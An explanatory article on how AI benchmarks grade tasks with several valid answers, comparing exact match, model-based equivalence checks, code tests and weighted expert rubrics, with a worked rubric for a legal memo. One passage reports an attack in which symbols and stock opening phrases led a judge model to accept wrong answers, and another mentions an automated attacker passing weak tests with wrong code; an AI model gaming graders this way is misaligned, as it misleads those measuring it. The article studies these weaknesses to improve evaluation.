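# Weighted rubrics and exact-match grading for benchmark tasks with several valid answers

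## What a benchmark score is, and how a task can have several valid answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people give to AI models to measure and compare what the models can do. Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. A task can be a short question, such as "What gas do plants release during photosynthesis?", or a long piece of work, such as writing a memo from a folder of documents. A model's response is the text or file it produces for a task.

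Someone then has to grade the response. For a short question, the benchmark's builders usually store a reference answer, here "oxygen", and compare each response with it. A few lines of code can do this if the response has to match the stored text exactly. If the comparison takes understanding, a judge makes it, who may be a person but is now often a second language model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union for outside testers of AI models, calls using a model as the judge "LLM-as-a-judge". It distinguishes question-answer pairs, which have set answers, from open-ended evaluations, which have "many possible correct responses".

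The score is the number that comes out. In the simplest case a correct response earns 1 and any other response earns 0, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks:

score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here k is the number of tasks and pᵢ is the mark for task i. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of the independent model-testing company Artificial Analysis, calls this figure pass@1 because the model has to be right at its first attempt. A model that answers 620 of 1,000 questions correctly should score 62%. If the judge wrongly fails 50 of those correct answers, the model scores 57%, and a reader who sees only the total cannot detect the error.

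Longer tasks are harder to judge. Suppose a company has two years left on a contract to buy parts, and either side can leave on 90 days' written notice. The company asks for written advice on whether it may end the contract early. One lawyer might advise it to give notice. Another might advise it to negotiate an exit, perhaps because it wants to leave in less than 90 days or needs the same supplier for other goods. Both pieces of advice are defensible, but the length of the notice period is a fact, and a memo that puts it at 30 days is wrong.

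### Four reasons why one stored answer may not be enough

The simplest reason a task can have several valid answers is that the same answer can be worded in different ways. "Oxygen", "O₂" and "they give off oxygen" are the same answer to the question about plants, and "90 days" and "ninety days" are the same notice period. Three calendar months can last from 89 to 92 days, so whether "three months" counts as the same answer depends on how strict the client needs to be. Answers can also differ in how specific they are. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) use the question "Where is the Colosseum?", to which "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" are all true and describe the same place. They found 206 questions in an existing dataset that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous even though the valid answers were compatible in this way.

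Other questions have several correct answers that differ in meaning but could in principle all be listed. If the supply contract names two grounds for immediate termination and the task is to name one, either is correct. *MAPLE* (2026), a benchmark of language models' factual knowledge, distinguishes three sources of such questions. The fact may have several values, as when a drug treats several diseases. It may have changed over time, as when a company has moved its headquarters. Or the answer may depend on the classification system the reader has in mind. *MAPLE* avoids the problem by using a language model to sort the candidate questions and keeping only those with a single valid answer.

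Many older benchmarks had no such filter. *A²Search* (2025) roughly estimates how many questions in seven of them have other valid answers. Five models that can search for information answered each question, and an automatic procedure then looked for answers that differed from the reference answer but had enough supporting evidence. It found such answers for 7.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, 12.7% in NQ and 19.7% in MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. The procedure could only find alternatives that at least one of the five models produced, and it may have accepted some that a careful person would reject, so the true shares could be higher or lower.

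A list of answers is no help with open-ended work. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and machines grade legal writing, calls a legal answer open-text when the candidate writes free prose that applies the law to facts and no answer key can list every acceptable text. German examination law has a rule for this situation. Examiners may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. The rule protects the conclusion and leaves the mark open, so a defensible solution with thin arguments can still earn fewer points than a strong one. Applied to the supply contract, this would mean that neither "give notice" nor "negotiate" can fail a memo, but that a memo which recommends negotiation without saying why should lose points. (Nagl's core case is the law exam, and the review does not claim that its findings carry over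 to practice tasks such as memos.)

Not every task with several valid answers is an ambiguous question that clearer wording would fix. Lee and colleagues call a question ambiguous if some of its valid answers cannot be true together under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the US state. "How should I organize my desk?" is not, because the many good suggestions are compatible. Rewording resolves the question about Georgia but doesn't help with the one about the desk. Legal questions fit neither group well. Two lawyers can read the same clause, understand the client in the same way, and reach opposite conclusions that an examiner would have to accept. On a literal reading of the definition, their question is ambiguous, but rewording it would not make the lawyers agree.

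Experts also differ over how good a given solution is. Nagl reports on a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts, using the model solution but no scheme of points. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average. Some of that spread probably arose because some graders were stricter than others, and it does not prove that the scripts contained different valid solutions. But it does mean that a benchmark builder who asks only one expert for the right mark may get one that other experts would not give.

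Finally, a response can be partly right. One memo recommends notice and gives the 90 days correctly but omits that the notice must be in writing. Another covers every point but gives the notice period as 30 days. The second is more dangerous, because a client who stops buying after 30 days is in breach of contract. If the second memo also calculates the contract's end date, that date will be wrong too. German examination law does not let an examiner penalise a candidate again for a mistake that follows only from an earlier one.

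### A taxonomy of semantic correctness

*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) turns these distinctions into eight classes for short answers. Each class describes how a response relates to the reference answer. One of the paper's examples is the task "Name three cities in Europe". The sample responses below are invented and assume that the reference answer is "Paris, Rome, Madrid".

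| Class | Meaning | Sample response |
|---|---|---|
| exact | identical to the reference answer | Paris, Rome, Madrid |
| equivalent | same meaning in other words | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain |
| alternative-correct | a different answer that is also correct | Vienna, Oslo, Lisbon |
| overinclusive-valid | correct, with further true information | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals |
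| partial | only part of what the task requires | Paris and Rome |
| overinclusive-invalid | correct, with further false information | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo |
| invalid | incorrect | Cairo, Lima, Tokyo |
| contradictory | contradicts the reference answer or the premise of the question | There are no cities in Europe |

The classes also have an order, from most to least correct:

exact ≈ equivalent ≈ alternative-correct ≥ overinclusive-valid > partial > overinclusive-invalid > invalid ≥ contradictory

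Responses that differ only in wording therefore count as "equivalent", and questions with a list of correct answers produce "alternative-correct" responses. Neither class should lower a model's score. Partly correct responses fall into several classes, ordered on the judgement that leaving something out is better than adding something false. A client asking about the supply contract would probably agree, because a gap in the advice may prompt a further question and an invented clause may not. Yotkova and colleagues present the order as a design choice and let users rearrange neighbouring classes, such as "partial" and "overinclusive-valid", to suit their purposes.

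To see whether real responses fall into these classes, they put 1,000 questions to three models that newer ones have since overtaken, and two people labelled the results. All eight classes occurred. The published counts, which come to 999 for each model, also make it possible to work out how many responses would pass under more and more generous rules:

| Classes that count as correct | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
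|---|---|---|---|
| exact and equivalent | 379 | 316 | 344 |
| the same, plus alternative-correct | 614 | 418 | 586 |
| the same, plus overinclusive-valid | 827 | 532 | 811 |

GPT-4o's result more than doubles from the strictest rule to the most generous one. Its lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash also grows, from 63 responses in the first row to 295 in the last, because Gemini gave far more partial answers (251 against 37) and far fewer that were correct but different from the reference. A scoring method that mishandles one class of response therefore lowers some models' scores more than others.

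These counts probably overstate how often a correct response differs from the reference answer, because Yotkova and colleagues took their questions from multiple-choice tests and removed the options. Without the options, a question that had one right answer out of four may have dozens. For example, many different endings would correctly complete "The sun is responsible for". Also, only one person labelled each response, so nobody knows how often a second person would have chosen another class.

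The taxonomy covers less than the four situations above. It assumes a reference answer exists, and it was tested only on short answers in English. It also gives each response a single label. The memo that states 30 days would need at least two, because it contains sound advice but contradicts the contract on the notice period. For a response of several pages, a single label gives little information about which parts are right.

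### Three ways to score a response

Benchmark builders have three main methods for grading tasks with several valid answers. Matching compares the response with a reference answer. Exact match gives full credit if the two texts are equal after light clean-up and none otherwise, while an equivalence check uses a rule or a model to decide whether they mean the same thing. Rubric scoring has a judge check the response against a list of criteria, each a checkable statement such as "states the notice period correctly", and combines the verdicts into a score using the points, or weights, assigned to each criterion. Whole-answer judging makes one decision about the entire response, either a grade or, in a pairwise comparison, a choice of the better of two responses.

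All three methods are in current use. Artificial Analysis uses a language model to check whether each response to the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond, a test of expert reasoning and knowledge, gives the same answer as the reference. For GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks on long professional documents, judges apply 1,275 criteria, and a response passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. For the 220 office tasks of GDPval-AA, a panel of judges compares responses in pairs, and the wins and losses determine an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. A fourth benchmark, AA-Briefcase, combines criteria with pairwise comparisons. When it takes an expert to judge the quality of the work, the choice is usually between criteria and pairwise comparisons. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which contains 30 legal tasks and practising attorneys' judgements under both methods, describes them as the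 two that dominate benchmarking.

The choice between analytic and holistic scoring is older than language models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to educational measurement, the field that studies tests and grades. In analytic scoring, according to the *Assessment Glossary* of the NCME, the American professional body for the field, the grader judges each critical dimension of a performance separately and then combines the results. In holistic scoring, the grader makes one judgement of the overall performance. Holistic graders may also use explicit criteria, but they weigh them in their own minds, whereas analytic scoring combines the separate judgements with a formula.

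Chen and colleagues add a finer-grained type, the atomic rubric, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no statement. One of their examples is HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Some education researchers would call such a list a checklist and keep the word "rubric" for descriptions of several levels of quality. Some rubrics apply to a whole type of task, such as legal memos, while what Nagl calls an instance-specific rubric covers only one task. A general rubric for legal memos can include "applies the contract's terms correctly", but only a rubric for this particular contract can include "90 days".

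## The case for a single checkable answer, and where matching fails

Before an exact-match program can compare anything, it has to find the final answer in the response. It then applies this rule:

score = 1 if n(x) = n(r) for at least one reference answer r, otherwise 0

Here x is the answer the program found, and n is the clean-up step, which usually lowercases the text and removes punctuation and articles.

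Exact-match grading requires no judgment. Two laboratories that run the same code on the same responses get the same scores, grading ten thousand responses costs almost nothing, and anyone who doubts a result can compare the response with the reference answer. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, recommends exact match where the expected answer has one standard form, and calls automated checks of this kind "reproducible, inexpensive, and easy to audit". A task whose only permitted outputs are "positive" and "negative", for example, doesn't need a judge.

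Exact matching is also unaffected by a response's style, which can mislead a language model acting as judge. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic graders, reports an attack that used single symbols and stock opening phrases. It raised the share of wrong responses that Llama-3-70B accepted to an average of 80.6%. OpenAI's o1 accepted only 6.0%, so the weakness varies greatly between judges.

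Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, argue for string matching over model-based checking. They had five models answer questions from TriviaQA, which stores many accepted names and spellings for each answer, and graded the responses both ways. No model scored above 3.8% when Qwen3-32B was the judge, and none scored below 87.5% when R1-Llama-8B was. People then checked 100 verdicts from each method. Qwen3-32B had rejected 43 of 51 correct answers, and R1-Llama-8B had accepted 64 of 70 wrong ones. String matching had missed 10 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones.

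This is good evidence that an untested judge can ruin a benchmark, but weaker evidence against judges in general. Three other models with the same grading instructions scored Qwen3-32B between 47.6% and 49.5%, not far from the 55.3% it got from string matching. All the judges were small open models, and much stronger models have since been released.

Jo and colleagues also relied on a model to find the final answer in a long response. They asked the model to restate the answer briefly, because fixed rules for finding it were so unreliable. On GSM8K, a set of short mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% under one such rule and 89.6% under another. The 3.3% score is perfectly repeatable, but it reflects the rule rather than the model's arithmetic.

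### Clean-up, longer lists and tolerances

Defenders of matching can concede that strict equality rejects some correct answers and still keep the principle by widening what counts as a match. The easiest way is to clean up answers more before comparing them. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples of correct mathematical answers that a checker may reject, such as "f(x)=2x" where the reference answer has spaces around the equals sign, or "∞" where it has "+∞".

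In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used configurations of mathematics checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that provably keep their meaning, so every rejection was an error. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For one checker in its default settings, spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection. Most of these failures should be easy to fix. The study does not show how many points a model would lose in practice, since real responses do not contain these variations in the same proportions.

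Clean-up can also change an answer's meaning, as when a rule that removes all punctuation turns "1.5" into "15". Sebastian Raschka adds that the builder should set the rules in advance and not adjust them after seeing a model's mistakes, since rules tuned to one model's outputs may favour that model.

Matching also rejects correct answers in real model responses. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected responses from several models, and used GPT-4o to label them as right or wrong. Its labels agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples. They then tested three popular rule-based checkers on one strong model's responses. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on a harder dataset. On general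 science questions, they accepted less than 60%.

The checkers also did worse when grading stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that these models solve harder problems, whose answers the checkers are more likely to misjudge. A benchmark with such a checker would therefore understate the lead of the best models.

Lists of accepted answers handle differences that no clean-up rule can remove, such as "Peking" and "Jicheng" for the former name of Beijing. They can also include answers that differ in meaning, such as the two grounds for immediate termination in the supply contract. A list works only if it is complete, and for a long time the lists in common use were not. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) tested 12 systems on 301 questions from NQ-open, a set of short factual questions. Two people judged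 the 1,490 different answers without knowing which system had given them, and a third settled disagreements.

Exact match had rejected 493 answers that the human judges accepted. In 50.3% of these cases, the answer meant the same as a reference answer. Another 20.6% came from questions with an incomplete list of reference answers, such as one that asked for a government monopoly in the United States but didn't list the Postal Service. In 15.0%, the answer was more or less specific than the reference, as with "1960" for "July 4, 1960". About 14% came from faults in the data, either ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers.

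Exact match underrated some systems more than others. InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions, tended to answer in long statements, and its score rose from 12.6% under exact match to 71.4% under human grading. The system that led under exact match rose only from 53.2% to 73.1%, and lost first place to InstructGPT when InstructGPT was given sample questions and answers in its prompt. These systems are now outdated, but a benchmark can still penalise a model for the form of its answers.

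An answer list can store patterns as well as fixed strings, so one entry can cover many wordings. Kamalloo and colleagues tried this on CuratedTREC, whose builders had also removed ambiguous and outdated questions by hand. Pattern matching ranked most systems in the same order as people did, but it underestimated the systems' accuracy by 9.9% on average.

For numbers, builders can set a tolerance. With a relative tolerance t, an answer x passes if

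|x − r| ≤ t × |r|

A relative tolerance allows for rounding, but it also lets in errors that are small in proportion and still matter. One of the checkers Xin tested had a tolerance of t = 0.0001. It rejected answers that were off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, but accepted them from 10,000 upwards, where an error of one is at most one part in ten thousand. Accepting such an error is harmless when the answer is a measured length, but wrong when it is a count.

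A tolerance also applies regardless of what the numbers describe. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of 200 verdicts on scientific outputs, in which the checker accepted circuit values that were off by one unit and rejected six surfaces that had the right shape but a different mesh of small faces.

### Equivalence checks by a model

Most of these failures are failures to recognise meaning, and the obvious remedy is to let a language model compare the two answers. Before builders could do that, they often gave partial credit for shared words:

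F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in response + words in reference answer)

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) show in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* that token-level scores track correctness poorly. For a question about what is typical of Southern California's weather apart from many sunny days, the reference answer is "infrequent rain", and the response "rain" scores 0.67 even though it drops "infrequent". A sea-level rise of "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against the reference "50–140 cm", although the two ranges are equal.

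They proposed a different test, in which a response passes if it contains all the relevant information in the reference answer and adds nothing misleading or superfluous. A response that is better than the reference answer can also pass. They collected more than 23,000 human ratings on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Among pairs of responses and reference answers that failed exact match, raters judged that 55% met the new test.

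A model can apply such a test automatically, but it introduces a new kind of error by accepting some wrong answers. When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT as the checker, the number of wrongly rejected answers fell from 493 to 149. This fixed most of the rejections caused by differences in wording and specificity, but many of those on list questions remained, since an answer missing from the list is not equivalent to anything on it. InstructGPT also accepted 30 of 47 wrong answers that contained invented details, while GPT-4 accepted nine of them.

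How much such errors matter depends on how often the model under test is right. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The rule-based one rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The model-based one rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Suppose these rates hold for a strong and a weak model that each answer 1,000 questions:

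| | Correct answers | Score from the rule-based checker | Score from the model-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 800 | 717 | 738 |
| Weak model | 200 | 179 | 436 |

For the strong model, the model-based checker misjudges 197 answers and the rule-based checker misjudges 83. The model-based checker still comes closer to the true total, because the wrong answers it accepts partly offset the correct answers it rejects. For the weak model, it reports more than twice the true score. The rule-based checker understates both models' scores but preserves the ratio between them.

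Newer checkers may do much better than this one. Builders can also combine rules with a model that checks only the answers the rules reject. Huang and colleagues found that this combination accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers, and that more than 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct.

*SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) applied a graded equivalence check to more recent models on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that adds questions the passage does not answer. On 10,000 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Claude Opus 4.6 under exact match by 86.66 to 85.21. For answerable questions, a third model then rated each rejected answer from 0 to 1 on how closely it agreed with a reference answer. With these ratings added, Claude led by 92.81 to 91.67.

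The reversal depends on partial credit, however. If only ratings of at least 0.95 count as correct, Gemini leads by 89.1 to 88.4, based on the published counts. The order therefore changed because of answers that only partly agreed with the reference answer. No equivalence check can determine whether those answers deserve credit, because that is a decision about the benchmark.

Sekharan and colleagues also gave the judge the passage without the reference answers and asked whether each rejected answer was complete and well supported. At a threshold of 0.95, it accepted 95.3% of Claude's rejected answers to answerable questions and 94.0% of Gemini's, whereas only 35.5% and 41.2% had counted as equivalent to a reference answer at the same threshold. If these judgments are correct, most of the rejected answers were good but would still have failed the equivalence check. But the judge also accepted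 over 90% of the answers to questions that SQuAD labels as unanswerable. Either many of those labels are wrong or the judge was lenient, and it is hard to tell which without human ratings of the same answers.

### Tests that reject correct programs

If the response is a program, the benchmark builder can run it against tests. Because tests check only what the program does, in principle they accept every correct solution, including those nobody thought of, which no other fix for exact matching does.

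Whether tests accept every valid solution depends in practice on where the tests come from. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard coding benchmark, consists of 500 bugs from open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check its fix. Those tests come from the change that developers originally made to fix the bug. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers write such tests to confirm one specific change, not to define what any solution must do.

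OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the task description left open, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the description never mentioned. One task requires a tool to read type hints in Python code. Its tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. Because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for its model, the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark.

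*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates that 23% of tasks in the whole benchmark have overly strict tests. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both predicted that some reasonable, correct solution would fail. Among tasks that earlier evidence had already classified, the models flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones.

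Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks and reran 2,186 solutions that had failed the original tests. Of these, 61% passed. Because loosening any test lets more solutions through, they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions passed those. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong, and the gain of up to 12 percentage points for the leading systems is an upper limit. But the gap between 61% and 29% is hard to explain unless many of the original tests rejected correct work.

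Strict tests can also reward memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not name, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A model that had learned less about the project could have written an equally good solution and failed.

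Loosening the tests brings back the opposite error, accepting wrong solutions. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were too weak to catch them. Gupta and Joshi cite a later study in which, for 28.5% of the tasks sampled, an automated attacker found a solution that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

### Rewriting the task so that one answer is right

The remaining fix is to change the question instead of the grading. A builder can drop every question with more than one valid answer, as *MAPLE* does, or add requirements until only one answer fits. For example, "How long is the notice period?" becomes "How many days' notice does the contract require?", and "three months" no longer fits. For factual questions this is often the best solution, because it takes little work and the question still tests the same knowledge.

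This is harder for larger tasks. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, gives models a list of requirements and the names of the functions the tests will call, but Aggarwal and Hu still flagged 35% of its 731 public tasks. They could not measure their method's false-positive rate on this benchmark. OpenAI's own audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, for reasons including overly strict tests, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

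Adding more detail to a task's requirements can give away the solution. The audit behind *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version with 642 tasks, found that overly long lists of requirements often transcribed the original solution. A task this detailed tests whether a model can follow a description rather than whether it can work out the solution.

The same happens when the legal memo task is changed from "Advise the company whether to end the contract early", which has several defensible answers, to "State the notice period and calculate the earliest end date". The new task has one answer, which a program could check, but it leaves out the advice the company wanted.

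### Which kinds of multiplicity remain

Clean-up and tolerances handle simple differences in wording and specificity, and a good equivalence check handles most of the others, provided the builder has decided how specific an answer must be.

Programs can also grade questions with several correct answers that someone can list, but an equivalence check is the wrong tool because those answers can differ in meaning. In the example from Yotkova and colleagues, "Vienna, Oslo, Lisbon" does not mean the same as "Paris, Rome, Madrid", but a program that looks up each name in a complete list of European cities would accept both. If a program can test whether an answer is correct, the builder does not need to foresee the answers.

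Any method that scores only 1 or 0 still can't give partly right responses partial credit, and the number of words shared with a reference answer is a poor measure of how much of the response is right.

Equivalence checks, multiple reference answers and execution tests do little for expert work with several defensible answers. "Negotiate an exit" and "give notice" are different advice, so an equivalence check would fail one of them. The builder could store both as reference answers, but then a memo that recommends negotiation without giving a reason would earn full credit. Such advice is defensible because of the argument for it, and there are too many good arguments to store. Graders also can't test a legal memo by running it, as they can with code.

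One reply is that such tasks do not belong in a benchmark. A score that depends on a judge's taste may be worse than no score, and a benchmark need not cover everything. Models that do well on checkable tasks may also tend to do well on the others, so leaving the others out would lose little. The concern about judges' taste has some force, as the judges in the TriviaQA experiment show. Testing the claim that little would be lost requires grading the other tasks by some method and comparing the results.

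Using only tasks with a single checkable answer would exclude a lot. In version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, three of the nine benchmarks rely wholly or partly on rubrics or pairwise comparisons, and they carry 35% of the total weight. They cover long office projects (15%), answers drawn from long documents (5%) and changes to open-source software (15%), though the software benchmark also uses tests and could keep that part. Of the 25% assigned to knowledge work, only the 5% for automated workflows in business software would remain. The index would still measure whether a model can complete a workflow correctly, but not whether it can write a sound analysis for a client.

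OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from its audit of SWE-bench Verified. It pointed to GDPval, where trained reviewers grade professional work as a whole, and called this approach costly "but increasingly necessary".

A benchmark can use both methods. GIM grades some items by answer matching and others with rubrics. Sebastian Raschka suggests combining methods within a single response, with automatic checks for whatever has a fixed answer, a judge for the rest, and separate scores for the two. For the memo, a program could check the 90 days and the end date, and the judge would assess only the advice.

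## The case for weighted rubrics, and how one is written

Supporters of rubrics point out that good legal memos have a lot in common even when they recommend different courses of action. Every good memo on the supply contract identifies the clause that governs termination and recommends something the contract permits. A criterion can state a shared property like these and leave the rest of the answer open.

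In *Criteria-Eval*, Baziotis makes this case for a benchmark that the company Samaya uses to test its software for financial analysts. Samaya's experts list statements that a good answer has to contain, such as Apple's revenue for a given year, instead of writing model answers. A language model then checks each statement separately. Reports with different structures and emphases can satisfy the same list. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also do without a reference report in *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for AI agents that research a question online and write a report. They argue that comparing responses with a reference report favours those that repeat it over valid ones that depart from it.

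Rubrics also record partial success. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, gives the example of a car on which a repairer and two lenders have competing claims. One response ranked the three claims correctly and earned 26 points, 10 for the order and 8 for each of two supporting reasons. It earned nothing on the criteria that required citing articles of the Civil Code. A grader that checked only the order would have given it full marks. Because each point is tied to one criterion, a lawyer who disagrees with the score can find the criterion they think was misjudged and check it against the response.

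Separate verdicts also help when comparing models. On *LexRubric*, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview earned nearly the same share of the available points overall (75.2% and 75.1%), but differed on the criteria for ethics and safety (42.6% and 59.8%). That gap is less certain because only 500 of the 12,337 criteria belong to that group, but a single grade for each response could not have revealed it.

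### How experts write the criteria

Writing a rubric starts with a list of requirements. Baziotis says that Samaya's experts first set a cutoff date, so that responses aren't expected to include later information, and then decide the scope, such as which companies to compare. They research the question in authoritative sources, without AI tools, and write one sentence for each point a perfect report would contain. Some requirements are stated in the question. Sharma and colleagues call others implicit, such as mentioning side effects when explaining a medical treatment, even if the question doesn't ask about them.

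Experts may overlook implicit requirements because they take them for granted. For *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for these requirements in finished work. They had a language model analyse 1,723 documents by finance professionals and kept the standards that appeared in at least 60% of the documents for an occupation. Brokers' research reports, for example, always have a risk section, although the instructions for writing the reports never mention it.

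The length of the list of criteria also depends on how hard the benchmark should be. Samaya asks for exhaustive lists so that its systems do not soon reach 100%. The writing guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) suggest that a model should fail about half the criteria, so a score of 50% on such a rubric does not mean that half the work is unusable.

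The writer then splits the requirements until each criterion tests one thing. Under the same guidelines, a criterion that asks a response both to name George Washington as the first US president and to mention his two terms becomes two criteria. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, explains that this prevents a response from being both right and wrong under a single criterion. But Wang and colleagues warn that reducing complex financial tasks to single facts would produce rubrics of more than 1,000 items, so they allow some graded criteria, such as one that gives up to four points for covering four named measures of risk.

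Each criterion also has to contain whatever the judge needs to apply it. "Mentions the capital city of Canada" becomes "mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa", and a criterion about the 2023 Nobel laureates in physics lists all three names. For the supply contract, "states the notice period correctly" becomes "states that the notice period is 90 days". Criteria for less definite requirements can include short examples. Sharma and colleagues found that adding examples brought a model judge's verdicts slightly closer to those of people, raising agreement by between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

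Next, the writer removes overlaps, so that a response doesn't gain or lose points twice for the same thing. This is hard to do. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) made it a rule for the rubric writers of *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, but one of their sample rubrics still has overlaps. It concerns a client in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer and now faces a wiretapping charge. Three of its criteria, worth 8 points each, are about whether the officer could expect privacy. One covers the driveway, one covers the search of the house, and one covers both places. A response that made the argument once, for both places, would probably earn all 24 points.

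So far the list contains only merits, and a response could have all of them and still include something harmful. Writers therefore add faults, preferably mistakes that a model might plausibly make. One example from *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional workbooks, is confirming a figure that the workbook contradicts. The benchmark's rubrics word faults as things to avoid, so even an empty response can meet these criteria. Akyürek and colleagues instead describe the fault itself and give it a negative weight, so a response loses points for committing it and gains nothing for avoiding it.

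### Weights and review

Samaya's checklists have no weights, and the score is the percentage of criteria met. In its sample checklist for a summary of an earnings call, putting the points in bold counts as much as stating the company's earnings per share. Weights are meant to prevent this. In *PRBench*, the writer first chooses one of six levels of severity and then a whole number within that level's range. "Critically important" criteria, which a response must meet to address the question, get 8 to 10 points. "Important" ones get 4 to 7 and "slightly important" ones 1 to 3. The other three levels are for faults and use the same ranges with negative points. The levels give writers a shared definition of a 9 or a 3, although each writer still decides which level a criterion belongs to.

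Finally, other experts review the rubric. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria and recommended 3,842 edits, removals, merges and splits, about one for every eight criteria. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a second expert checks every criterion and its weight, and senior experts then recheck about 30% of the tasks.

Builders can also test a rubric on real responses. *LexRubric* had three models of different sizes from the same family answer each question, and flagged rubrics that gave a smaller model the higher score or barely separated the three. Experts approved the repairs, and *LexRubric* dropped tasks that still did not separate the models. Experts had written rubrics for 872 tasks, of which at most 649 remained. This test catches vague criteria, but it assumes that the larger model gives the better answer. It would therefore flag a sound rubric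 if the smaller model had answered the question better, and the remaining tasks may favour large models.

Reviewers' approval of a rubric can also overstate how much experts agree on what it should contain. Independent experts who reviewed the *PRBench* criteria, which others had written, endorsed 93.9% of them. At that rate, a typical rubric of about 18 criteria contains one that another expert would reject. Baziotis reports that when two experts independently wrote checklists for the same question, an answer written to satisfy the first expert's list met only about 29% of the second's. The two figures come from different benchmarks, and Samaya's demand for exhaustive lists probably lowers the overlap. Still, they suggest that experts readily accept each other's criteria as reasonable even when they would have chosen different ones. Samaya collects several lists for some questions for this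 reason.

### A rubric for the supply contract

Applied to the memo about ending the supply contract early, these steps might produce the following short rubric, in which a response can earn up to 20 points:

| Weight | Criterion | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | identifies the clause that governs termination | one particular clause |
| +5 | recommends a course the contract permits, with reasons | notice, negotiation or any other permitted course |
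| +3 | states the notice period correctly | "90 days" or an equivalent |
| +2 | names a cost of the chosen course | any real cost of that course |
| −6 | advises a step that would itself breach the contract | any such step |

A memo that recommends giving notice and one that recommends negotiating an exit can both earn all 20 points, because the criteria for the recommendation and its drawback don't require a particular choice. Grading against a single reference answer would not allow this. The drawback of giving notice might be losing a supplier the company needs for other goods, and the drawback of negotiating might be a payment for early release. The judge has to know enough about contracts to tell whether a stated drawback is real.

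The criteria for the clause and the notice period specify the clause number and "90 days", so each amounts to checking a short answer against a reference, as exact-match grading does. Together they carry 13 of the 20 points, so nearly two thirds of the score depends on facts with one right answer. A writer could defend this by arguing that advice based on the wrong clause is worthless, but the client asked for advice, and only 7 points are for that.

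The recommendation criterion breaks the rule that each criterion should test one thing, because it requires both a permitted course of action and reasons for it. Splitting it would give some of the points to a memo that said only "negotiate". Keeping the two parts together has the same effect as the German examination rule, which protects a conclusion only if the candidate has argued for it.

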